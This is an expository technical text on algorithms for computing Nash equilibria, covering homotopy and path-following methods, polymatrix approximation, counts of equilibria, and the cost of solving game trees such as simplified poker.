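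Balthasar proved in *Equilibrium Tracing in Bimatrix Games* that the linear tracing procedure is another special case. Dividing all payoffs at stage t by t does not change which strategies are best. It gives each strategy its original payoff plus a bonus of λ = (1 − t)/t times its payoff against the prior, so b is the list of payoffs against the prior. The multiplier λ is infinite at t = 0 and zero at t = 1.

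In the game with rows Top and Bottom and columns Left and Right, the uniform prior gives bonuses of 1.5 for Top and 2.5 for Bottom. At λ = 1 both rows earn 3.5 against Left, which is the tie that the tracing path reaches at t = 1/2.

### Equilibria that the path misses

The equilibrium graph is connected, but the part of it above a single line of games may contain closed loops of equilibria separate from the main path. They are closed because the main path already contains the only equilibria at very large positive and negative λ. Each loop crosses λ = 0 an even number of times, and a program that starts from large bonuses never reaches the loop.

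Turocy ran Blum and Shelton's implementation of the method, which Gambit uses, on the three-player game with two strategies each and nine equilibria on which repeated simplicial searches had failed. It found seven of the nine equilibria in one run, with 16 support changes. Both equilibria in which all three players mix lay in the same cell. Inside that cell, λ rose from −0.24 to above zero and then fell to −1.13. In a two-player game, λ cannot reverse direction within a cell.

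The run missed two equilibria, one in which everyone plays their first strategy and one in which the first two players mix equally while the third plays their first strategy. Since it missed only these two, they must lie on one loop. Other methods reach them easily. Turocy's simplicial runs all ended at the pure equilibrium, and the logit path ends at the mixed one.

A different bonus vector gives a different line through the space of games, and equilibria that lie on a loop above one line may lie on the main path above another. Gambit can therefore repeat the search with several random vectors. By default, it assumes that a path has no more equilibria once λ has fallen to −10. This is a practical limit that doesn't follow from the theorem.

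A random vector does not remove ties from the target game itself. Turocy tried a second three-player game, which has a continuum of equilibria. The path came within 0.00003 of an equilibrium where a line segment and a curve of other equilibria meet. In that equilibrium, the first player plays the first strategy, the second player plays the second, and the third plays the first with probability 1/4. At λ = 0.000025 the program stopped because of excessive numerical error, without reporting an equilibrium. Programs need to correct the drift that builds up over many finite steps, but the game itself caused this failure.

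### How many equilibria a game has

The number of equilibria in a typical game shows how many a single path can miss. *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) calculates the average number of equilibria in random games where each player's list of payoffs is uniformly distributed on a sphere. Independent, normally distributed payoffs give the same average, since rescaling a player's payoffs does not change the equilibria.

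McLennan's formula treats each combination of supports separately and multiplies two factors. The first is the expected number of equilibria that use every strategy in the smaller game formed by these supports. The second can be read as the probability that such an equilibrium survives when the players regain their other strategies. For pure strategies, the smaller game has one cell and one equilibrium, so the first factor is 1. With n players and d strategies each, the second factor is the chance that no player prefers another strategy, which is 1/dⁿ. There are dⁿ cells, so the average number of pure equilibria is 1 whatever the values of n and d.

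The average number of equilibria is much larger when mixed equilibria are included. For games with four players and six strategies each, Herings and Peeters cite McLennan's estimate as "2.037", with a standard error of 66. The point must be a thousands separator, because they give the figure as an example of a huge number and a standard error of 66 would make no sense for a mean of about two. The estimate is therefore 2,037 equilibria, spread over 63⁴ (about 15.8 million) combinations of supports.

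Nearly all of these equilibria are mixed. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) summarizes results showing that the number of pure equilibria in a large random game approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of such games therefore have no pure equilibrium.

*A bound on the proportion of pure strategy equilibria in generic games* (1993) proves that a generic game with 2k + 1 equilibria has at least k in which some player randomizes. The result can be explained with the global Newton method. The main path has one more crossing with λ falling than with λ rising, and each loop has equal numbers of both. The determinant of J is therefore negative at k of the 2k + 1 equilibria. At a pure equilibrium J is the identity matrix, whose determinant is 1, so these k equilibria must all be mixed.

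The maximum number of equilibria can be far above the average. *The maximal number of regular totally mixed Nash equilibria* (McKelvey and McLennan, 1997) gives the maximum number of isolated equilibria that use every strategy, excluding those that small payoff changes could destroy. After one strategy per player is set aside, this maximum equals the number of ways to divide the remaining strategies among the players so that each receives as many as they contributed and none of their own. For three players with two strategies each, the maximum is 2, as in Turocy's game. It is 10 for three players with three strategies each and 44,127,009 for four players with six strategies each.

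No quick test is known for whether a list of equilibria is complete. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that finding more than one equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard, which means a fast general method would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Blum and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a second equilibrium exists is NP-hard in games with many players, when each player has only two strategies and is affected by at most four others.

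## Why local steps can keep to a global path

With three or more players, a program cannot calculate a whole curved path at once. It evaluates the payoffs and their derivatives at the current profile, takes a short step and repeats. It never has information about the rest of the path, yet it usually ends at an equilibrium of the whole game.

### Why reducing regret is not enough

A simpler local method would measure how far a profile is from equilibrium and always move in a direction that reduces this distance. A player's regret is the most that player could gain by changing strategy, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when the largest regret is zero. This game shows how such a method can fail:

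| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Top is always better for the row player, and Left is better against Top, so the only equilibrium is Top against Left. Suppose the row player plays Top with probability 1/2 and the column player plays Right. Both players then have a regret of 1/2. More weight on Top raises the column player's regret, and more weight on Bottom raises the row player's. If the column player moves a small probability h to Left, Top's probability must rise by more than about 1.5h to keep the row player's regret below 1/2, but by less than about 0.5h to keep the column player's regret below 1/2. No small change lowers the largest regret, so the method stops at a profile that is not an equilibrium.

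A path of equilibria passes through this profile when the row player gets a bonus of λ for Bottom, the column player gets a bonus of 2λ for Right, and λ is lowered from above 1 to 0. While λ is above 1, the only equilibrium is Bottom against Right. The probability of Top rises from 0 to 1 at λ = 1, and the probability of Left rises from 0 to 1 at λ = 1/2. Top against Left then remains the equilibrium down to λ = 0. Along this path, the largest regret in the original game falls from 1 to 1/2, rises back to 1 and finally falls to 0. The program can follow the path even where regret rises, because it keeps to exact equilibria of the altered games.

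*Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games* (Berg and Sandholm, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids local minima of regret by searching the whole strategy space. It divides the space into boxes and discards a box when the regret at its centre is too large to fall to zero anywhere inside. The algorithm always finds an epsilon-equilibrium, but its worst-case bound is 2²⁷ − 1 iterations, or about 134 million, for three players with two strategies each, payoffs that span one unit and an epsilon of 0.01. With ten strategies each, the bound is about 2²⁴³.

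### One step along a curve

In the three-player version of the running game, let q be the probability of Left and c the probability of West. Define

F(q, c) = 4q + 4qc − 3,

which is the payoff of Top minus that of Bottom. The last stretch of the path in that game satisfies F = 0. It starts at q = 3/4 and c = 0 and ends at q = c = 1/2, where the bonus for East, 2q − 1, reaches zero. A predictor-corrector method follows it in two stages.

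The predictor moves along the tangent. At the starting point, F changes by 4 per unit of q and by 3 per unit of c, so lowering q by 3 units for every 4 units added to c leaves F unchanged to first order. A step of length 0.25 in this direction leads to q = 0.6 and c = 0.2, where F is −0.12 because the path bends away from its tangent.

The corrector is Newton's method. At the new point, the derivatives of F with respect to q and c are 4.8 and 2.4. If they were constant, the shortest move that brings F back to zero would add 0.02 to q and 0.01 to c. This move leads to (0.62, 0.21), where the remaining error is 0.0008. A second correction reduces it to about 0.00000004.

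Without corrections, a second tangent step from (0.6, 0.2) would reach q = 0.5 at c = 0.4. The bonus for East would then be zero, and the program would stop with the wrong value of c. Corrections prevent errors from accumulating because the program computes each one from the error in the equilibrium equation. When the bonus reaches zero, the program can repeat the corrections until only rounding error remains.

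Herings and Peeters contrast this with simplicial methods, which exactly follow an approximation of the curve, whereas a predictor-corrector method approximately follows the curve itself. Take the triangle whose corners (q, c) are (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). F equals −1, 1 and 0 there, and linear interpolation replaces the curve with the line 4q + 2c = 3. One pivot finds this line exactly, but at c = 1/4 the line gives q = 0.625, while the true curve gives 0.6. However, the pivot always identifies the next triangle, whereas a tangent step can land near the wrong curve. Govindan and Wilson (2008), in *Computing Equilibria of N-Player Games with Arbitrary Accuracy*, derive a version of the global Newton method that uses a triangulation and then reduces epsilon step by step towards zero.

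### The argument that small steps arrive

The case for predictor-corrector methods combines five claims.

1. A path leads from the known starting point to a solution of the target problem.
2. For almost every starting point or game, the path does not branch, and its equations have full rank at every point.
3. Full rank means that every point on the path has a surrounding region in which Newton's method converges back to the path.
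4. The path is closed and bounded, and one can choose the widths of these regions so that they vary continuously. A continuous positive function on such a set has a positive minimum, so some width r works everywhere. Other solution curves do not touch the path, so r can also be small enough to exclude them.
5. A tangent step of length h misses the path by at most about kh²/2, where k is the largest curvature. If h is small enough for this to be less than r, the corrector returns to the same path a little further along. The path has finite length, so finitely many steps reach the end.

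Because the error scales with the square of h, halving the step to 0.125 in the example reduces the error in F from 0.12 to 0.03 before any correction. If the path has kinks, the argument applies to each smooth piece, and the program must find the kinks exactly. On an infinite path, such as the logit path, the argument applies up to any finite value of the precision parameter.

Existence comes from Browder's theorem or the structure theorem. The words "almost every" in the second claim come from the transversality theorem, which Herings and Peeters apply to the payoffs and the prior. Suppose the equations contain a parameter a and have full rank when a counts as an additional unknown. Then for almost every fixed value of a, they also have full rank without it. The equation

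x² = (t − 1/2)² + a

is a small example. Its derivative with respect to a is never zero, so the theorem applies. When a = 0 the solutions are two lines that cross at t = 1/2, and a program that arrives there has no unique way forward. For any positive a, there are two separate curves, one above zero and one below. The general recipe for path-following methods in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (2025) uses the same theorem to obtain a smooth path, which a standard predictor-corrector method then traces.

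The argument proves that a small enough step exists but does not give its size. The minimum width, the largest curvature and the length of the path all depend on the whole path, which the program has not yet traced. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) derives bounds on the regularity and length of such paths that hold with high probability when random noise perturbs the problem. No useful bound of this kind is known for an arbitrary game.

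### When two curves come close

Let a = 0.0001 in the equation above. At t = 1/2, the upper curve is at x = 0.01 and the lower at x = −0.01. Suppose a program following the upper curve has reached t = 0.45, where x = 0.051. A tangent step to t = 0.55 gives x = −0.047. Two Newton corrections with t fixed at 0.55 then give x = −0.051, which is on the lower curve, while the correct value is x = 0.051.

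The corrections don't reveal the mistake, because they converge quickly and leave almost no error. With a step half as long, the program reaches t = 0.5 at x = 0.002 and needs five corrections to settle at the correct point, x = 0.01. A program that sets its step length by how quickly Newton's method converges would shorten its next step after this correct result and lengthen it after the jump.

At t = 1/2, Newton's method reaches the upper curve only from positive x, so it must start less than √a below that curve. If a is 10⁻³², √a is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. The theorem still guarantees two separate curves, but the program cannot distinguish them.

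In Herings and Peeters's smoothed tracing procedure, every arc other than the path being followed has both ends at t = 1. A program that jumps to one of these arcs still finds an equilibrium, but not the one that Harsanyi's procedure selects, so the jump matters only if the user wants that particular equilibrium. A program can also jump to a closed loop and go round it indefinitely.

An example in the documentation of QuantEcon's *GameTracer.jl* probably shows an incomplete path. It applies the global Newton method to a game almost identical to Turocy's game with nine equilibria. The method finds all nine with one random bonus vector but only two with another. Since a complete path normally yields an odd number of equilibria, the second run probably stopped early or missed a crossing.

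### Ties in the target game

If the target game has a continuum of equilibria, its equations lose full rank there, and the region in which Newton's method works may shrink to nothing as the path approaches the continuum. Turocy's run of the global Newton method on such a game failed with an error of 0.0109, just above the default limit of 0.01 in QuantEcon's interface to the same code.

On the same game, Gambit's logit program approached one of the equilibria in which all three players mix. Logit play changes smoothly at any finite precision, and the program can stop before precision becomes infinite. Its output did not show that this equilibrium belonged to a continuum.

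According to Gambit Project's *Equilibrium computation*, the logit and global Newton methods are globally convergent and eventually reach any required accuracy. Turocy's failed run shows that this does not hold for every game and run. The theorems apply to almost all games and assume the path is followed exactly, whereas the program takes finite steps.

Full rank is necessary along the whole path, not just at its end. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* describes a method that starts from a game constructed so that all its equilibria are known. The method follows a separate path from each root of that game's equations, including complex roots, to a root of the target system. Even if the target game has only isolated equilibria, an intermediate game may have infinitely many.

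### Choosing the step length

After each correction, Gambit's logit program lengthens its next step if Newton's method converged quickly and shortens it if convergence was slow. In Turocy's run on the nine-equilibrium game, the first step raised the precision parameter by 0.028 and the last by about 93,000. Each step was roughly a tenth longer than the one before, so the parameter passed one million in 159 steps. If every step had been as short as the first, the program would have needed about 36 million steps.

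Gambit's global Newton program instead takes 100 steps in each support cell by default, which the user can change to trade speed against security. After every third step, the program runs up to ten Newton iterations to correct w, the vector that encodes both the strategies and the payoffs. Blum and colleagues add an adaptive rule that takes smaller steps where error builds up quickly. The rule saves the most time when few strategies are in use, because the equations are then nearly linear.

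### Changing the bonuses to cancel an error

If the Newton corrections do not reduce the error enough, Govindan and Wilson use what they call a "wobble". Instead of moving the point back to the path, they change the bonuses so that the path goes through the point. The current w satisfies the path equation exactly if the new bonus vector is

b = (w − R(w) − V(R(w)))/λ,

where R(w) is the current strategy profile and V gives the payoff of each pure strategy against it.

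In the three-player example, the uncorrected step led to q = 0.6 and c = 0.2, where Top earns 0.12 less than Bottom. The bonus for East is 0.2 there, so λ = 0.2 if East's entry in b is 1. A wobble adds an entry of 0.6 for Top, which gives Top a bonus of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The row player is then indifferent between Top and Bottom, and the profile is an exact equilibrium of the altered game. Both bonuses still shrink to zero with λ, so the target game is unchanged. The new path also ends at q = c = 1/2.

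Any profile that the program reaches at λ = 0 is therefore still an equilibrium of the original game, up to numerical error. However, the program is no longer guaranteed to reach λ = 0, because that guarantee covers only the path that starts from large bonuses in one fixed direction. After a wobble, the current profile lies on the path for a different direction, and this path may be a closed loop. Wobbles are also more disruptive near the target, because the formula divides the error by λ. An error of 0.12 changes an entry of b by 0.6 at λ = 0.2 but by 60 at λ = 0.002.

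Blum and colleagues report that the Newton corrections and wobbles occasionally make the program cycle. They recommend random restarts and smaller steps when this happens. QuantEcon turns wobbles off by default, so a run stops when its error is too large instead of continuing without a guarantee.

### Approximating the game by two-player games

Long paths take many steps because the payoffs are curved. A linear approximation can be accurate over a short distance. For the product xy near x = y = 0.5, the first-order approximation is

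0.25 + 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.5(y − 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25.

Near x = y = 0.5, the product xy is approximately 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25. At x = y = 0.6 this gives 0.35, and the true value is 0.36. At x = y = 1 it gives 0.75 instead of 1. If x and y are probabilities chosen by two opponents, the terms 0.5x and 0.5y each depend on only one of them. Near a given profile, a game with many players therefore resembles a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with each opponent.

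Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Computing Nash equilibria by iterated polymatrix approximation*, use this resemblance to avoid following a curve. In the polymatrix game for a profile σ of the original game, the payoff to strategy a against an opponent's strategy a′ is what a would earn on average if that opponent played a′ and the remaining players followed σ. These payoffs are the entries of the Jacobian DV(σ), which the global Newton method also calculates. With six players and ten strategies each, there are 3,000 of them, compared with six million payoffs in the full table.

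The two games are connected by an identity. With n players,

V(σ) = DV(σ)·σ/(n − 1).

The product DV(σ)·σ equals (n − 1)V(σ). In the row of DV(σ) for a strategy a, the entries for one opponent are a's expected payoffs against each of that opponent's strategies, averaged over the remaining players' strategies. Multiplying by σ averages these entries using the opponent's probabilities, which gives the full expected payoff Vₐ(σ). Each of the n − 1 opponents contributes this amount, so the sum is (n − 1)Vₐ(σ).

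At σ, every strategy's payoff in the polymatrix game is therefore n − 1 times its payoff in the original game. This common factor does not change which strategies are best, so σ is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the polymatrix game for σ.

The equilibrium conditions of a polymatrix game form a linear complementarity problem, so a variant of the Lemke–Howson algorithm can solve them by pivoting. Iterated polymatrix approximation starts from a random strategy profile σ, finds an equilibrium σ* of the polymatrix game that approximates the original game at σ, moves σ towards σ* and repeats. When σ and σ* are close enough, it returns an approximate equilibrium. With two players, the polymatrix game is the original game, so solving it once is enough.

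### Why the iteration may not converge

The three-player game shows what happens if the program adopts each σ* in full. The column player's payoffs depend only on the probability p of Top, and Left earns 4 − 6p more than Right. In the polymatrix game, the column player also plays against the third player, and there Left earns 4 − 6p₀ more than Right, where p₀ is the probability of Top in σ. The column player is indifferent between Left and Right when these two differences sum to zero, which happens at p = 4/3 − p₀.

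If σ is uniform play, then p₀ = 1/2 and the polymatrix game has one equilibrium, with p = 5/6 and q = c = 1/2. The polymatrix game for this new profile also has one equilibrium, which is uniform play. The program would alternate between the two profiles forever, even though the true equilibrium, with p = 2/3, lies halfway between them.

Moving only part of the way removes the problem in this game. Moving halfway reaches the equilibrium in one step, and moving a fiftieth of the way, the default in QuantEcon, reduces the remaining distance by 4% each time. Blum and colleagues instead use the last two iterations to estimate how σ* responds to changes in σ, and adjust the move accordingly.

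Smaller moves do not always work. A polymatrix game can have several equilibria, so even if σ is an equilibrium of the original game, the pivoting algorithm may return a different one. As σ changes gradually, the equilibrium the algorithm was finding may also disappear, and σ* then jumps to another. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, so it does not guarantee that this iteration has a fixed point.

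Berg and Sandholm cite Govindan and Wilson's observation that the method typically converges but can get stuck in some games. The Gambit Project's 2023 manual page for *gambit-ipa* describes the program as experimental and not extensively tested. On Turocy's nine-equilibrium game, the program returned the pure equilibrium that the global Newton run had missed. On the game with a continuum of equilibria, it reported the profile in which all three players use their first strategy. This is not an equilibrium, because the first and second players could each gain 3 by switching alone.

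### Starting the path from a nearby game

An approximate equilibrium can shorten the global Newton method's work. As in a wobble, a program can choose bonuses that make it an exact equilibrium of a slightly altered game. The method then starts from that equilibrium and removes the bonuses.

Suppose the approximation for the three-player game is p = 0.66, q = 0.51 and c = 0.49. Top earns 0.0396 more than Bottom, Left earns 0.04 more than Right, and West earns 0.0098 more than East. Adding bonuses of these sizes to Bottom, Right and East makes each player indifferent between their two actions. The usual start would need to give Bottom a bonus above 5 to make it the best choice whatever the others do.

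Convergence from this start is not guaranteed either, because the new starting profile may lie on a loop that never reaches λ = 0. Blum and colleagues found that the method always converged in their experiments, as long as they configured the polymatrix iteration to search for a good approximation. If path-following fails, the iteration can refine the starting profile for another attempt. Other approximate algorithms can also supply a starting profile.

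A path can be long even when it starts from a nearby game. In the earlier game where Top always earns the row player 0.001 more than Bottom, Bottom against Right was an epsilon-equilibrium for epsilon = 0.001. A bonus of 0.001 for Bottom makes this pair an exact equilibrium. As the program removes the bonus, the row player must move from Bottom to Top and the column player from Right to Left, so the path crosses the entire strategy space.

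## What happens when the normal form comes from a game tree

When a game is given as a tree of successive moves, a program can convert the tree into a payoff table and then follow a path as before. But the table is often so much larger than the tree that a single step takes too long.

### Trees, information sets and behaviour strategies

Play begins at the root of the tree and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, which gives every player's payoff. At each node that is not a leaf, either a player chooses the branch or chance determines it, with probabilities all the players know. An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, so the player must choose the same way at all of them.

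The example here is a simple form of poker with k cards of different rank. Two players each ante one dollar, and chance deals each of them one card, which only its holder sees. Player 1 can pass or bet another dollar. After a pass, the higher card wins the antes. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose the ante, or call with another dollar, and then the higher card wins everything. With 13 cards there are 13 × 12 = 156 deals. Each can end in three ways (pass, bet and fold, bet and call), so the tree has 468 leaves. Player 1 has 13 information sets, one for each card, and each contains 12 nodes because the opponent may hold any of the other cards. Player 2 also has 13, all after a bet.

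The methods in this section assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) defines this as the requirement that all nodes in an information set follow the same sequence of that player's own moves. The poker game satisfies this because each player moves only once. A bridge partnership modelled as one player lacks perfect recall, because that player sees one partner's cards at one turn and only the other's at the next.

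A behaviour strategy gives a probability distribution over the available moves at each information set. For player 1 in 13-card poker, it consists of 13 betting probabilities. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning that the two reach any given leaf with the same probability whatever the opponents do.

### From the tree to the table

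A pure strategy in a tree game fixes in advance a move at each of the player's information sets. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, compare it to a "how-to-play manual". The number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of moves at the player's information sets, so a player with d information sets and A moves at each has A^d pure strategies (Kroer 2022, *Lecture Note 6*).

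In 13-card poker, each player therefore has 2¹³ = 8,192 pure strategies, and the table has 8,192² = 67,108,864 cells. Each cell contains the average result over the 156 deals. A fourteenth card adds only 78 leaves to the tree, for a total of 546, but it doubles the number of pure strategies each player has and quadruples the number of cells. With 52 cards of different ranks, the tree has 7,956 leaves and each player has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ pure strategies.

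With three cards, each player has eight pure strategies, and one can find an equilibrium by hand. Player 1 always bets with the highest card, never bets with the middle one, and bluffs with the lowest with probability 1/3. Player 2 always calls with the highest card, never calls with the lowest, and calls with the middle one with probability 1/3. Suppose player 1 holds the lowest card. Passing loses 1. Betting loses 2 if player 2 has the highest card. If player 2 has the middle card, betting wins 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 2 with probability 1/3, which averages 0. The two cards are equally likely, so betting also loses 1 on average, and player 1 is indifferent between passing and bluffing.

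In the table, player 1 plays "bet only with the highest card" with probability 2/3 and "bet with the highest and the lowest" with probability 1/3. The other six rows have probability zero, but a program that works on the whole table still stores and updates them.

### Why merging strategies does not help enough

Many pure strategies include instructions for situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The reduced normal form merges pure strategies that differ only in such instructions. For example, a player who decides up to ten times in a row whether to stop or continue has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies but only 11 reduced ones, because instructions after the first stop have no effect.

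In the poker game no strategies merge, because the deal decides which of the 13 information sets a player reaches. Von Stengel calls information sets parallel when the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish them. Such sets typically arise when a player learns something about a chance move or an opponent's move. Each combination of moves at parallel information sets is a separate strategy, so the size of the reduced normal form is in general still exponential in the size of the tree.

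Kuhn's version of poker, which Farina uses as an example, has both kinds of information set. Player 2 may bet after a pass, and player 1 must then fold or call. With 13 cards, this tree has 780 leaves. Player 1 has two decisions for each card, and so 4¹³ = 67,108,864 pure strategies. Merging leaves three plans per card (bet, pass then fold, pass then call), or 3¹³ = 1,594,323 strategies. Player 2 moves only once, so merging removes none of player 2's 67,108,864 strategies.

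Merging strategies can also change which equilibrium the logit path selects, because it changes the path's starting point, which is uniform play over the strategies. Player 1 bets with probability 1/2 if the original strategies are equally likely, but 1/3 if the reduced strategies are.

von Stengel and colleagues studied trees with two moves at each node, in which players know every earlier move except the opponent's latest. A tree with N nodes has on the order of 2^√N reduced strategies, compared with 2^N unreduced ones. This is a large saving, but with 512 leaves the reduced table still has 65,536 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 2.1 billion cells.

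### What one step costs

In a two-player game with d pure strategies per player, the Lemke–Howson algorithm keeps two systems of d equations. Each pivot rewrites one system, which takes about d² multiplications because each equation has about d coefficients that can change. In exact arithmetic, the numbers also gain digits along the path, so later pivots take longer.

Each step of a simplicial method requires a payoff calculation and a pivot. The payoff calculation finds the payoff of every pure strategy at the new corner of the grid, which takes 2d² multiplications if both players use all their strategies there. On a grid where probabilities are multiples of 1/10, at most ten strategies per player can have positive probability, so in 13-card poker the payoffs take at most 163,840 multiplications. The pivot takes more, about (2d)² multiplications, because it updates a linear system with 2d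 + 1 equations.

The global Newton method and the smooth homotopies solve about 2d linear equations at each step, which takes time proportional to (2d)³. In 13-card poker, the two players have 16,384 strategies in total. A dense matrix of that size takes about 2.1 GB in double precision, and solving the equations takes about 4.4 × 10¹² operations, up to a constant factor. At 100 billion operations per second, one step takes about 44 seconds.

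| | 13 cards | 20 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves of the tree | 468 | 1,140 |
| Lemke–Howson pivot, d² | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Simplicial pivot, (2d)² | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| Newton or smooth step, (2d)³ | 4.4 × 10¹² | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

With 20 cards, the same computer would need almost three years for one step of the last kind.

Von Stengel and colleagues solved reduced tables with an exact pivoting method on a 400 MHz computer, and measured both the number of pivots and the time per pivot. When the tree grew from 64 to 128 leaves, the average number of pivots rose only from 14.8 to 20.5, but the average time per pivot rose from about 0.05 to 1.2 seconds. With 256 leaves, the matrix was too large to store.

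The global Newton method can avoid much of the cubic work when most strategies have probability zero. An unused strategy's column of the matrix J is a column of the identity matrix, so the program needs to solve equations only for the strategies in use. If each player uses 14, the system has 28 equations instead of 16,384. The program must still check the payoffs of all 16,384 strategies to see which one becomes a best response next. Logit and barrier paths cannot use this shortcut because they give every strategy positive probability.

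### More moves and more players

The table also grows with the number of players. With n players and d strategies each, the work of computing the Jacobian's payoff sums grows like dⁿ, while the work of solving the linear equations grows like d³. With two players the equations take most of the work, with three both grow like d³, and with four or more the payoff sums take most of the work unless d is very small.

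Suppose a third player joins 13-card poker and, after a bet, players 2 and 3 decide at the same time whether to call. There are 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716 deals with five endings each, so the tree has 8,580 leaves. The normal-form table has 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, cells. Compared with the two-player game, the tree is about 18 times larger and the table is 8,192 times larger.

Working on the tree removes the growth that comes from combining moves at different information sets, but not the growth that comes from having many players who all move. If twenty players each make one yes-or-no decision at the same time, the table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells and the tree has the same number of leaves. Blum and colleagues write the expected payoff as a sum over all the leaves, which in this case has as many terms as the sum over the table.

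Such games need a description that takes account of who affects whom. Blum and colleagues give the example of landowners on both sides of a road who each build a factory, a shopping mall or houses. With 20 landowners, the full table has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, cells. But each landowner's payoff depends on at most four choices, their own and those of the neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road, so 3⁴, or 81, numbers per landowner are enough.

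### Ties that random payoffs do not remove

If someone fills in a payoff table at random, the game is nondegenerate with probability one. Random payoffs at the leaves of a tree have no such effect, because one leaf can fill many cells. In Kroer's model of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States either does nothing, which gives payoffs of 0 to the United States and 2 to the Soviet Union, or responds. After a response the Soviet Union chooses between nuclear war (−1000 each) and compromise (2 and 1):

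| | Nuclear war | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **Respond** | −1000, −1000 | 2, 1 |
| **Do nothing** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Both cells in the bottom row come from the same leaf, so if the United States does nothing, both Soviet strategies are best responses, whatever the payoffs at that leaf. Doing nothing is a best response whenever the Soviet Union plans war with probability at least 1/501, so the table has a continuum of equilibria. Small changes to the leaf payoffs move the threshold but do not remove the continuum.

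The payoff table for the poker game has the same problem on a larger scale. If player 1 always passes, player 2 never moves, and all 8,192 of player 2's strategies are best responses.

Ties also occur when every information set is reached. Suppose player 1 is indifferent between betting and passing with two cards. Then four pure strategies are equally good: bet with both, with either one or with neither. Indifference with two cards imposes two equations on player 2's probabilities, which a mixture of three pure strategies can normally satisfy. A nondegenerate game allows at most three best responses to such a mixture, but here there are four. If player 1 is indifferent with ten cards, a mixture of 11 strategies can have 1,024 best responses.

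Several mixed strategies can also produce the same behaviour. Betting with both cards half the time and with neither otherwise gives each card a betting probability of 1/2. So does betting with only the first card half the time and only the second otherwise.

In a pivoting method, these ties often make several variables reach zero together. The lexicographic rule still determines the next step, but von Stengel and colleagues found that it often had to compare many columns of the system, sometimes all of them, before finding a difference. They consider exact arithmetic mandatory because rounding errors can hide a tie or create a false one.

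The convergence theorems for smooth paths cover almost all payoff tables, but tables derived from a tree can be among the exceptions. The 13-card poker tree has 936 payoffs at its leaves, while a general table the size of its normal form has about 134 million. This tree's tables therefore form a set of measure zero, and a theorem about almost all tables may fail for every one of them. Random bonuses on the pure strategies break payoff ties during most of a global Newton run, but the ties return as the bonuses shrink to zero, and the equations may lose full rank there.

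Many of the equilibria that a program finds for a game tree differ only in moves that the players never reach. On trees with 128 leaves, von Stengel and colleagues started their algorithm from 100 different points per game and found an average of 44 equilibria, which led to only seven different probability distributions over the leaves.

### Generating strategies only when the path needs them

Most pure strategies usually have probability zero, so a program can try to store only the others. Robert Wilson's 1972 paper *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* gives a method of this kind that follows the Lemke–Howson path without writing out the normal-form table.

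The minimum ratio test is the difficult step because it has to find the first strategy to become a best response among all those the program has not stored. Wilson's method first calculates how far the mixture could move if only the stored strategies mattered. It then uses the tree to find the opponent's best response to the resulting mixture. If that response earns no more than the strategies already in use, the pivot is correct. Otherwise, the program adds it to the test, which shortens the move, and searches the tree again.

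Suppose that in three-card poker player 1 bets only with the highest card, and a pivot moves player 2 from calling with the middle and highest cards towards calling only with the highest. Let c be the probability that player 2 calls with the middle card. No stored strategy stops c from falling to 0, but a search of the tree shows that at c = 0 player 1 can gain 1/6 on average by also betting with the lowest card. The program adds this strategy, which ties with the current one at c = 1/3. A second search at c = 1/3 finds nothing better, so the pivot ends there, after the program has examined two of player 1's eight strategies.

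Perfect recall makes each search of the tree fast. For a fixed opposing strategy, the program starts with a player's last information sets, chooses the best move at each and works back towards the root. All nodes in an information set follow the same earlier moves by that player, so the best choice there does not depend on how likely the player was to make those moves. In 13-card poker, the search for player 2's best response makes 13 comparisons between calling and folding, each over 12 possible opposing cards, instead of calculating 8,192 payoffs.

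Because the final search at each pivot covers all pure strategies, the method follows the same path as Lemke–Howson on the full table, so the same convergence proof applies but the path is no shorter. Von Stengel notes that Wilson's description does not guarantee that the number of stored strategies stays small. Von Stengel and colleagues consider the method still slow because each pivot may need many searches.

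### Equilibria with small supports

In the poker game, player 1 needs to mix at most 14 pure strategies in an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 bets with card i with probability bᵢ. If player 1 decides separately for each card, all 8,192 pure strategies can have positive probability. Instead, player 1 can draw one random number u between 0 and 1 and bet with every card for which bᵢ is greater than u. Each card still leads to a bet with the right probability. As u rises from 0 to 1, the set of betting cards can shrink at most 13 times, so there are at most 14 such sets, each corresponding to one pure strategy.

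Replacing a mixed strategy with another that has the same behaviour does not change the probability of any leaf, whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium after the replacement, and every equilibrium of 13-card poker can be converted this way into one in which each player uses at most 14 pure strategies.

In 1996, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that every mixed strategy in a finite tree game has an equivalent one whose support is no larger than the tree. A program can construct such a small mixture from a behaviour strategy in polynomial time. For a player without perfect recall, finding such a mixture from the probabilities it must reproduce is NP-hard.

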